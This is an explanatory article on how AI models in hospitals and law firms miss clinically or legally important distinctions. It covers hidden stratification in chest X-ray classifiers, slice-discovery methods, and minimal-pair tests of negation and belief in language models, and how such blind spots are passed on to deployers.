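# Telling Hospitals, Law Firms and Other Deployers What an AI Model Cannot Distinguish

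## What a conceptual blind spot is and who needs to know about it

A conceptual blind spot is a distinction that matters for an AI model's task but that the model's outputs do not reliably reflect. A program that reads chest X-rays can score well overall but do much worse on untreated collapsed lungs. A legal research tool can find the right case but present a lawyer's argument as the court's ruling. The hospitals, law firms and other organisations that use such systems usually did not build them. They buy them based on a few summary figures, but their staff act on individual outputs.

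Those figures are often high. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, routinely score above 90% on exams like those for a US medical licence, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). But when Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven current systems 32 real patient cases, nearly all with an X-ray or scan attached, the best system passed eight. The researchers picked each case because it contained something they expected a model to get wrong, and they may sell grading against the test to AI developers, so the failure rate should not be taken as an everyday one. Still, all seven systems missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, which a hospital could not have predicted from exam averages.

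### The paired-input test

A minimal pair is two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in some concept $c$, such as a statute that reads "must" and the same statute with "may", or a patient's history with and without the one symptom that separates two diseases. For any input $x$, $o(x)$ is the answer a competent expert would give, and $f(x)$ is the model's output. The model has a blind spot for $c$ if, over many minimal pairs where the expert's answers differ ($o(x) \neq o(x')$), the model's outputs are nearly always the same ($f(x) = f(x')$).

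Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, stated this condition for a single pair. They contrasted it with the opposite fault, the focus of most of the research until then, in which a network's output changes when someone alters a few pixels that should not matter. They also produced sets of visibly different images for which an image classifier returned exactly the same probabilities across all 1,000 categories. The definition above uses a rate because a single such pair could be an isolated case.

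*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned minimal pairs into a routine test. The experts who built a test set edit some of its items slightly so that the right answer changes. In one item, an astronaut's career follows a normal course "once" NASA picks her. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. The model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. A failure exposes a gap around that item, but a pass does not rule one out, because nobody can write every slight variation of it.

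*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a medical version with 5,383 pairs of patient histories in which a small edit changes the correct diagnosis from one disease to another. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, diagnosed 54% of the unedited histories correctly. When given the edited versions of those histories, it repeated the old diagnosis 52% of the time, switched to the correct new one 29% of the time, and gave a third disease in the remaining cases. Only the 52% is evidence of a blind spot in the sense above, because a switch to a third disease is still a change in output, even though the diagnosis is wrong. The same way of counting carries over to current systems and ordinary patients, but the percentages will not, because *MedEinst* uses cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

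Language models are poor at writing the edits unaided. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), they had to alter a clinical case just enough to change the answer. Of their 672 invalid attempts, 57% did not change it. Chen and colleagues also used a language model to write their edits, but they gave it distinguishing symptoms from a medical knowledge base. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the resulting pairs and accepted 96%. Asking a model to explain the difference is not enough either. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that seven models of that period correctly defined concepts such as the sunk cost fallacy 94% of the time. Even after a correct definition, the models failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example.

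When a model returns a score instead of a label, a tester has to decide how close two scores must be to count as the same output. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) tested programs that score how faithfully a simplified legal text keeps the meaning of the original. Replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may) in a Quebec statute, for example, turns a duty into an option. Across 373 edits that each reversed the legal effect, the scores from seven similarity measures moved by only 2% to 4% of the gap between the score for an identical sentence and the score for an unrelated one. All seven still scored the identical sentence above the altered one every time, so a tester who checked only whether the score dropped would have passed them. Baral notes that the test still lacks a control with edits that keep the meaning. Without it, a large drop may show only that a measure reacts to any edit.

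Testers can build a minimal pair only if somebody has thought of $c$. They can also measure performance separately on a slice, a subset of cases that share something a person can name. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blind spot as a slice of this kind, a coherent set of images on which a classifier does significantly worse than on the rest. For example, skin-cancer classifiers sometimes perform differently when a surgeon's pen mark is in the picture. A slice shows where a model fails, but testers may then need minimal pairs to find out which concept is responsible. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces such failures to training data in which important examples are missing (no black cats among the cats) or an irrelevant feature is misleading (the dogs are mostly on grass).

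### Random errors, fabrications and badly set alarms

Every model also makes mistakes that no concept unites. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same tasks, usually 30 times or more, and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A user can often get rid of variance, the error that differs from run to run, by running the model again. A conceptual blind spot is part of the model's bias, the error that recurs on every run, so rerunning the model does not remove it.

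A one-off fabrication is a form of variance. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked the same question several times about the target of the drug sotorasib. Sometimes it names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The paper's detector samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It catches these fabrications, but the paper states that it does not help when a model is wrong in the same way each time.

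Sameness is also what current models mostly produce on clear questions. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, put 175 such questions to frontier models 20 times each, and the models took a single position all 20 times on 71% to 94% of them, depending on the model. So a nurse who asks again and gets the same answer has learned little about whether it is correct. Asking a rival product helps less than one would hope. On nine of the eleven multiple-choice cases that Sharma and colleagues used, most of the seven systems chose the same wrong option. (The pull towards agreement was milder over the whole set: two systems shared a verdict 74% of the time on average, where independent failures would have given 67%.)

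A badly set alarm threshold is hard to tell apart from a blind spot, and doing so requires three basic measures. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines them for medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system catches. If 100 patients have pneumonia and the alarm sounds for 60 of them, sensitivity is 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. If the alarm sounds 200 times and 60 of those patients have pneumonia, positive predictive value is 30%. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the model gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

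Most detection models output a score and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but usually lowers positive predictive value. It doesn't change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. When a model misses most cases in one group, the AUC within that group therefore helps show whether a lower threshold there might be enough. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts on X-rays and used software to sort the test images into 15 groups. In one group the classifier caught 15% of true cases, but its AUC was 0.82, so the scores ranked these patients fairly well and the threshold was wrong for them. In another group it raised the alarm for 98% of the images with an enlarged heart and 98% of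 those without. The AUC there was 0.67, so no choice of threshold would fully fix the problem.

### What an overall figure hides

A model's sensitivity depends partly on the patients it is tested on. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One study of the test compared infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from the orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity of 97%. Another tested the general population and found 72%. If one in ten of the doctor's patients with symptoms has a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's.

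A blind spot can make a model miss a larger share of cases at a hospital than it did in the developer's tests. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 true cases, 800 of type A and 200 of type B. The model catches 95% of type A and 50% of type B, or 86% overall. If four in five of a hospital's true cases are type B, the model would catch only 59% of them overall at the same detection rates for each type.

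| Per 1,000 true cases | Type A | Type B | Total caught | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's test | 760 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 860 | 86% |
| Hospital | 190 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 590 | 59% |

The developer can truthfully report 86%. The hospital misses 410 cases in every thousand where the developer's test missed 140.

Nobody at the hospital could work this out from the 86%. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the sensitivities on the two slices, the overall figure gives one equation, $0.8\,s_A + 0.2\,s_B = 0.86$, which many pairs of values satisfy. A model that catches all of type A and 30% of type B scores 86% overall, but it would catch 44% of cases at the hospital. A model that catches 82.5% of type A and all of type B has the same overall score, but it would catch 96.5% at the hospital. The hospital's sensitivity could be anywhere between those two values. Given both slice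 figures, the hospital needs only its own share of type B to calculate its sensitivity: $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.59$.

The calculation assumes that type B patients at the hospital resemble those in the developer's test. Local validation (testing the model on the hospital's own data) would check that. It would reveal the 59% even without any slice figures, but would not explain it.

A 50% detection rate on type B does not by itself prove a blind spot. If the model also raises the alarm for half of the patients who look like type B but do not have the condition, its alarm does not help distinguish them from real type B patients. If it rarely gives such false alarms, a lower threshold might catch many of the missed cases.

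### Who knows, and who needs to

The developer is the organisation that builds or supplies the model or the product around it (called the "provider" in EU law). The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital, a law firm or a school district. The end user is the person who acts on an output, such as a nurse, a doctor or a lawyer. In the example above, each has information that is of limited use without the rest. The developer has the slice figures, the hospital knows its mix of patients, and the nurse may be able to see that the patient is type B.

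Knowledge of a blind spot can stop at any of five points along this chain:

1. Nobody knows. As Plumb and colleagues point out, collecting the right labels in advance would require a developer to anticipate every relevant kind of failure.
2. Only the developer knows, perhaps from internal tests or complaints.
3. Outside researchers know, because they tested the product themselves.
4. The deployer's review committee knows, whether from local validation or from a document such as a model card, a short structured summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limitations.
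5. The person at the screen knows, at the moment of deciding.

The order is not fixed. Outside researchers can find a fault before the developer does, and a warning can reach a committee and go no further. The first two points look alike from outside. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in which fewer than 4% of devices came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% came with information on age groups. A hospital reading a file without this information cannot tell whether the developer never measured results for those groups or measured them and withheld them.

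The end user may see no hint of a blind spot in the output itself. Among the cases that Sharma and colleagues graded, no system expressed doubt on any that it failed.

Four questions place any particular case on this chain:

- Which distinction did the model miss?
- Who found it, and how?
- Whom did they tell, and in what form?
- What did the deployer do?

Form matters in the third question because the committee may read a line in a technical manual that the nurse never sees. On the fourth question, a deployer that learns of a blind spot can retrain its staff, change the threshold, restrict the model to type A patients, switch it off, or carry on as before.

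## Chest X-ray classifiers that miss untreated collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a pneumothorax classifier separately on patients with and without a drain. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 closely matched the published result for the model the classifier replicated, and did not show this difference.

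The model performed best on patients who already had a chest drain, for whom it was least useful. Once a drain is in, somebody has already diagnosed the pneumothorax and the danger has usually passed. Patients without a drain need the alarm because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

### One label for two clinical situations

The classifier was a public copy of CheXNet, a research model from 2017. It was trained on ChestX-ray14, a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. The label "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung) covers both treated and untreated patients, and 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a chest drain. During training, a network learns to use whatever predicts the label. A drain is easier to see than the thin edge of a collapsed lung, and the two appeared together so often that detecting the drain was a good way to predict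 the label.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the general problem of a model performing differently on unlabelled subgroups within a class. They expected it when a subgroup is rare, its labels are unreliable, its visual signs are subtle, or something that does not cause the condition tends to appear alongside it, as the drain does here.

The model's AUC for untreated patients is only 0.77, so lowering the alarm threshold could not close the whole gap. The paper also reports positive predictive values of 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without, but these are weaker evidence because they depend on how many cases each group has. If both values are calculated with the same false alarms, a group a quarter the size of the other would have a value of 0.69 against 0.90, even if the model detected both equally well.

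The AUCs have a loose end of their own. When a model ranks two groups of cases against the same non-cases, its overall AUC is the average of the two group figures, weighted by each group's share of the cases:

$$0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.77 \approx 0.91$$

The paper reports 0.87, so the three figures probably do not all use the same non-cases. The mismatch of 0.04 is small next to a gap of 0.17 and doesn't undermine the finding. But a hospital that wanted to recalculate the overall figure for its own mix of patients would need to know exactly which X-rays each figure covers.

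Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, found the gap by looking through the model's mistakes and seeing that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as "drain" or "no drain" to measure the model's performance on each group. The model was a research copy, not a product, so the warning went to readers of the paper, and no hospital had to decide what to do about it.

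### Listing, auditing and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three approaches, including looking through mistakes, which they call *error auditing*. Its advantage is that the auditor needs to label only the groups that look worrying. But it depends on one person noticing a pattern, and a dangerous but rare group may contain too few mistakes for one to show.

In *schema completion*, somebody lists the clinically important subclasses in advance and labels the test data accordingly. The researchers did this for a hip fracture model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital that had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. It caught only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of subtle fractures. Cervical fractures made up only 13% of the cases but about seven of the twelve that the model missed. A professional body could agree on such a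 list and expect every developer to report results for each subclass. But the list can include only subclasses its author knows about, and a new treatment can leave marks on X-rays that no existing list mentions.

The same approach showed that labels can also be at fault. In MURA, a public set of bone and joint X-rays marked "normal" or "abnormal", the researchers' model had an AUC of 0.98 on images with metal hardware but 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease. The dataset had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. The researchers doubt that this gap would harm anyone, since degenerative disease is seldom urgent or unexpected. Large gaps don't always matter clinically, so deciding which ones do takes clinical judgement.

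*Clustering* automates part of the search. The researchers took the internal numbers that the network computes for each pneumothorax image just before its final answer, and used a standard algorithm to sort the images into two to five clusters by similarity. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On MURA, the same procedure barely separated the known subclasses, with hardware in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. The algorithm also doesn't identify what distinguishes the clusters, so a person still has to look at the images and find the difference. Comparing two clusters helps because the absence of a drain is hard to notice in a set of images that all lack one.

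### A product trained with drain labels

Developers can also add the missing labels to the training data. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. Three specialist radiologists determined the correct findings for 2,557 X-ray studies. For simple pneumothorax, the kind that has not pushed the heart and windpipe to one side, the product's AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without a drain.

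The gap had gone, at least in these data. Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels. They point out that the largest drop (to 0.968) was for patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups that the training labels left out. They admit that this evidence is circumstantial, because a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. The study tested one finished product, so it can't show how the same network would have done without the extra labels. The product's maker paid for the study and employed most of its authors, although Oakden-Rayner, one of the authors it did not employ, declared no interests. The test images came from the same population as the training images, so a hospital elsewhere would still need to validate the product locally.

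Neither result applies to general-purpose models that can read images. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, such models had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on pneumothorax-related findings in intensive care X-rays. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the rate of correct all-clears, so a model that always gave the same answer would also score 0.50. Experienced intensive care doctors averaged 0.77 on the clearer images and 0.99 on the poorer ones. The higher score on poorer images is odd and probably reflects how few positive cases there were.

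### How automatic slice discovery works

Annalise could label drains because people already knew that drains mattered. Slice discovery methods look for groups that nobody has thought of. They need a set of test images with correct labels, so that the model's errors are known, and they all follow roughly the same steps:

1. Turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images get similar lists.
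2. Search the space of embeddings for regions where the model makes many errors.
3. Show a person the images from such a region.
4. Have the person name what the images share.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, take the embedding from the last hidden layer of the model under test. Their method then moves a "spotlight" through that space. Suppose image $i$ has the embedding $x_i$ and the loss $\ell_i$, a number that is large when the model is confidently wrong. A spotlight with centre $\mu$ and tightness $\tau$ gives each image a weight:

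$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\ 0\right)$$

An image at the centre has weight 1, and one far away has weight 0. The method looks for the centre and tightness that make the average loss under the spotlight as large as possible:

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

Without the condition on the right, the spotlight would shrink onto the single image with the largest error. For images, the minimum size $S$ was 2% of the dataset. The search starts with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset and gradually narrows it. After finding one region, the method discounts the errors there and searches for another.

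For a model that guessed gender from photographs of faces, successive spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor light and Asian faces, even though the method had no access to labels for age or race. It did less well on chest X-rays. When d'Eon and colleagues ran it on a model trained to detect pneumonia, they recognised two groups, images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast. Both were also fairly easy to see just by looking at the worst errors. The researchers could not tell what the remaining groups had in common, partly, they thought, because they lacked expertise in radiology.

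Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, try to automate the naming as well. Their method, also called Domino, uses embeddings from a model such as CLIP, which its developers trained on pictures paired with text so that a picture and a description of it end up close together. Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of several slices and looks for the slices that best explain the data. The fit of image $i$ to slice $j$ is

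$$P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the image's embedding, $y_i$ the correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction. The first two factors favour slices of similar images. The last two favour slices in which the model makes the same kind of error, such as missing a pneumothorax every time. A larger $\gamma$ gives the errors more influence, at the risk of putting together images that have little else in common.

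Domino names a slice by averaging the embeddings of the slice's images and subtracting the average embedding for the slice's most common class. The difference should represent what makes these images unusual for their class. Domino then compares it with the embeddings of a list of phrases and returns the phrase that matches best. It cannot suggest "no chest drain" unless that phrase is on the list.

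### Recovering blind spots that researchers planted

To test a slice discovery method, researchers need a model whose weak groups they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The weak group was rare in the training data in some cases and had unreliable labels in others. In the rest, the right answer tended to occur with an irrelevant feature, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the weak groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photograph cases, the first name it suggested for a group was right for 35% of the rare groups, 39% of those with unreliable labels and 41% of those involving an irrelevant feature.

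On photographs with an irrelevant feature, Domino's search did worse than a much simpler method that sorted the images only by type of result (correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct all-clears). Oakden-Rayner found the chest drains in a similar way, by looking through the false alarms and the misses. When a model relies on a single misleading clue, the misses may consist mostly of cases without that clue, in which case a more elaborate search adds little.

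Plumb and colleagues wanted to know every blind spot in a model, so they generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to say whether a square was present. They planted between one and three blind spots in each network by mislabelling certain kinds of picture during training. The networks got about 99% of the other pictures right and almost none of the planted kinds. Each discovery method could propose up to ten groups of pictures as possible blind spots. The researchers counted a blind spot as found if at least 80% of its pictures fell within proposed groups in which at least 80% of the pictures came from that blind spot. They repeated the test on ordinary photographs, with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

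| Method | Blind spots found, pictures of shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, flattens the embeddings to two dimensions before looking for clusters. Barlow is an older method that uses a decision tree. Even with the easier limits, every method did much worse on photographs, and the best missed about half the blind spots. They also found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had more than one, often because they merged two into a single group. Results from models with a single planted fault therefore look too good, since a real model may have several. Narrow blind spots such as "elephants with people" were harder to find than broad ones such as "zebras". The blind spots were also created artificially, by mislabelling,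 and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether natural ones are easier or harder to find.

Later methods have scored higher. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* groups test images by which training images most affected the model's answers, so that the errors in a group should have the same cause. It beat earlier methods on two benchmarks, one of them the pictures of shapes. But no method can find a group that is missing from the test data, so *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) generates pictures of rare subgroups from text descriptions. This requires an expert to specify in advance which features to vary, which is also the main weakness of schema completion.

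### Whether people name the groups correctly

Even when a method finds the right images, somebody still has to work out what they show. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave this task to 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model detected everyday objects in photographs, and the researchers had planted no errors in it. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 images. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's mistakes. For each group, the student wrote a hypothesis about where the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

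The researchers then checked each hypothesis on a new selection of images that matched its description, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching images to test. The students were right 35% of the time with random mistakes, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had recovered planted blind spots better than Domino, so a high score on that test does not guarantee that people will draw the right conclusion.

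Hypotheses that fit nearly all the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, against 61% for all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. This is probably because these methods deliberately collect errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that gathers the other 10% produces a set of images that everyone would describe in the same way and that the model always gets wrong. Anybody who saw only that set would wrongly conclude that the model cannot handle zebras with people.

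The students did not always agree on a description either. Three of them looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

### From a cluster of images to a written warning

Before a developer can warn anyone about a cluster of badly classified X-rays, someone has to give the cluster a name that a clinician would recognise, because a hospital can't look out for "cluster 7" or estimate how many of its patients belong to it. Someone then has to collect images that fit the name, including those the model got right, and measure the model's performance on them. Oakden-Rayner did both by labelling chest drains in all the pneumothorax images in the test set, not just the missed ones, so a document can report the model's performance for patients without a chest drain.

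If a developer doesn't check the name given to a cluster, the warning may be wrong. Even with Domino, students' hypotheses about images of familiar things such as giraffes and aeroplanes failed about a quarter of the time. Naming a cluster of X-rays also requires someone who can read them, as d'Eon and colleagues found. A hospital that acted on a wrong name would spend time double-checking the wrong patients and might trust the model too much on the rest.

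Language models can do some of the naming. In *SEAL*, Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, to label groups of misclassified texts. For groups of more than about 25 texts, the labels often became as vague as "customer reviews of products", so the researchers split large groups into smaller ones. A current model would probably write better labels, but they could still be wrong about where the errors lie, so someone would have to test them on new examples.

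Recent work has improved the search for groups of medical images on which a classifier does poorly, but identifying what the images in each group have in common remains unsolved. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Domino to group images without using the correct diagnoses, although these are still needed to measure accuracy within each group. In a test on 22,281 chest X-rays, a classifier for enlarged hearts was about 90% accurate in most groups, but the method repeatedly found some where accuracy was below 60%. An analysis by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other conditions, revealed no group that weak. The weak groups did not correspond to any of those attributes, so they could not be named from the records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes the same difficulty across medical imaging, where clinically important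 failures do not always correspond to the information developers have.

The method did better on skin lesions, where the groups matched visible features such as colour and size. One group had 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the classifier was right about only 5% of them, so it must have called nearly all the benign lesions malignant. But the method sorts images partly by the classifier's own predictions, so this group may be little more than a collection of false alarms. The classifier's accuracy on all lesions that look like these may therefore not be 5%. To find that accuracy, a developer would have to define the group by appearance and test the classifier on it again.

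Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain*, clustered X-rays by the strength of their patterns at each level of detail, from coarse to fine, a property that people can hardly see. They then measured the AUC of classifiers for three lung conditions, not including pneumothorax, in each cluster. The AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size, sometimes nearly twice as much. Neither visible features nor patient demographics readily explained the differences.

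Developers may never find a name for groups like these that means anything to a doctor. Software could still compute the profile of each new X-ray and attach a caution when it falls into a cluster where the model performs poorly. Halimi and colleagues propose using the profiles to predict how reliable a model will be, though they did not test such a caution on clinicians. A doctor who saw the caution would know to trust the result less, but not what the model was likely to have missed.

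## Language models tested on negation, belief and medical urgency

Slice discovery starts from a model's errors and looks for a concept that explains them. When a model takes text, a tester can instead start with a distinction that someone in the field already worries about, write it into the input and check whether the output changes. This requires no access to the model's internals, so a hospital or law firm can test a product it has bought.

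### Writing and scoring a pair

A hospital might use a chatbot to read radiology reports and decide which patients go on a list for pneumonia follow-up. To test whether the chatbot handles negation, a radiologist writes two versions of a report that differ only in one line, which reads "signs of pneumonia" in the first and "no signs of pneumonia" in the second. The chatbot should answer yes to the first and no to the second. The question, the order of the answer options and the model's settings must stay the same. The radiologist also has to check that nothing else in the report gives the answer away. If both versions end with "start antibiotics", a model might say yes both times because of that line, and the test would reveal little about negation.

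Suppose the tester does this with 100 reports, and the model puts every patient on the list. It is right on 100 of the 200 inputs, or 50%, which could pass for partial skill. Scoring by pair, as Gardner and colleagues did, removes that impression. With $x_i$ and $x_i'$ as the two versions of report $i$, and $o$ and $f$ again as the expert's answer and the model's, the score is the share of pairs with both answers right:

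$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=o(x_i)\ \text{and}\ f(x_i')=o(x_i')\right]$$

A model that always answers yes scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. The tester also needs edits that keep the meaning, such as replacing "no signs of pneumonia" with "no evidence of pneumonia", as a control, which *LexFlip* lacked.

It is hard to change one feature of a test case while holding everything else fixed. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 clinical cases in a patient's own words and told it not to add or remove facts. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals and rejected eight, four of them because they sounded less urgent. Without that check, the researchers might have blamed a model for missing urgency that was no longer in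 the text.

### Negation in models that match images to text

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested models of the same type as CLIP, which match a picture to a caption by comparing their embeddings. Given an X-ray with embedding $v$ and the captions "signs of pneumonia" ($t_+$) and "no signs of pneumonia" ($t_-$), such a model picks the caption with the higher similarity. Its choice depends on the sign of

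$$v \cdot t_+ - v \cdot t_- = v \cdot (t_+ - t_-)$$

If the two captions have almost the same embedding, this difference is close to zero for every X-ray, and which caption scores higher may depend on something unrelated to the lungs. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the models often gave "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding.

The benchmark has about 79,000 examples. In one task, a model chooses between four captions for a photograph. Most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%. On one set of photographs, OpenAI's original CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it named something absent.

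A score of 3% is far worse than guessing, so CLIP must have favored the wrong captions. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The right caption is "This image does not include a cat", and a wrong one is "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" will match the word "dog" to the dog and choose the wrong caption. Most of the models did tend to pick captions that denied something visible in the picture.

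For the medical test, the researchers used X-rays and two specialist models, BioMedCLIP and CONCH. Each model first had to choose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" (a pale area that can be a sign of pneumonia) and "This image shows Atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung). It then had to choose between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy was 15.8% lower on the second question for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH.

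These two figures are weaker evidence than they look. The first question asks which of two findings is present, while the second asks whether one finding is present, so some of the drop could come from the second question being harder rather than from the word "not". CONCH's developers built it for microscope images of tissue, so its larger drop is also a poor guide to how an X-ray product would do.

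The evidence from ordinary photographs is stronger, and the usual remedies did little there. A version of CLIP with 632 million parameters did no better on the caption test than one with 86 million. ConCLIP, which its developers had trained specifically to handle negation, did no better either. Alhamoud and colleagues had more success when they trained CLIP further on millions of captions containing negation, although they report the gain in accuracy as 28% in their abstract and 40% in their introduction.

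These models are more like components that a developer might build into an image search tool or a classifier, and none is a chatbot. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that answer questions about pictures, using 7,379 two-choice questions that contained a negation. The models did substantially worse on these than on the original questions. Performance first fell as models got larger and then rose, so moving from a small model to a medium-sized one could make this problem worse. *Bi-MCQ* (January 2026) still described negation in such models as unresolved. The scores are out of date because newer models have replaced most of those tested, but a product that contains an old CLIP model may still have the fault.

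### What a speaker believes and what is true

A psychiatrist needs to record that a patient believes the neighbours are poisoning him, whether or not they are. A lawyer may need to establish what a witness believed, even if the witness was mistaken. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on distinctions like these with 13,000 questions.

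The models had the most trouble with questions of the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The right answer is always yes, whether *p* is true or false. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of believing that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, confirmed 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from 2025, confirmed over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief.

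If a user says they believe *p*, replacing a true *p* with a false one should not change the answer to "Do I believe that *p*?" A model whose answer changes is reacting to a difference it should ignore, which is the opposite of a blind spot. The blind spot shows up when the tester changes the question instead. If *p* is false, the answer to "Do I believe that *p*?" is still yes, but the answer to "Is it true that *p*?" is no. A model that says no to both has treated them as the same question.

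Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, both questions. On false claims, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, answered the belief question correctly 59% of the time and the truth question 83% of the time. It therefore answered both correctly for between 42% and 59% of the claims, depending on how much its errors overlapped.

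The results also depended on the verb. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones with "I believe", and 50 points higher with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points lower on true claims. A developer who disclosed only the result for "believe" would give deployers a number that might not apply to how their clients or patients talk.

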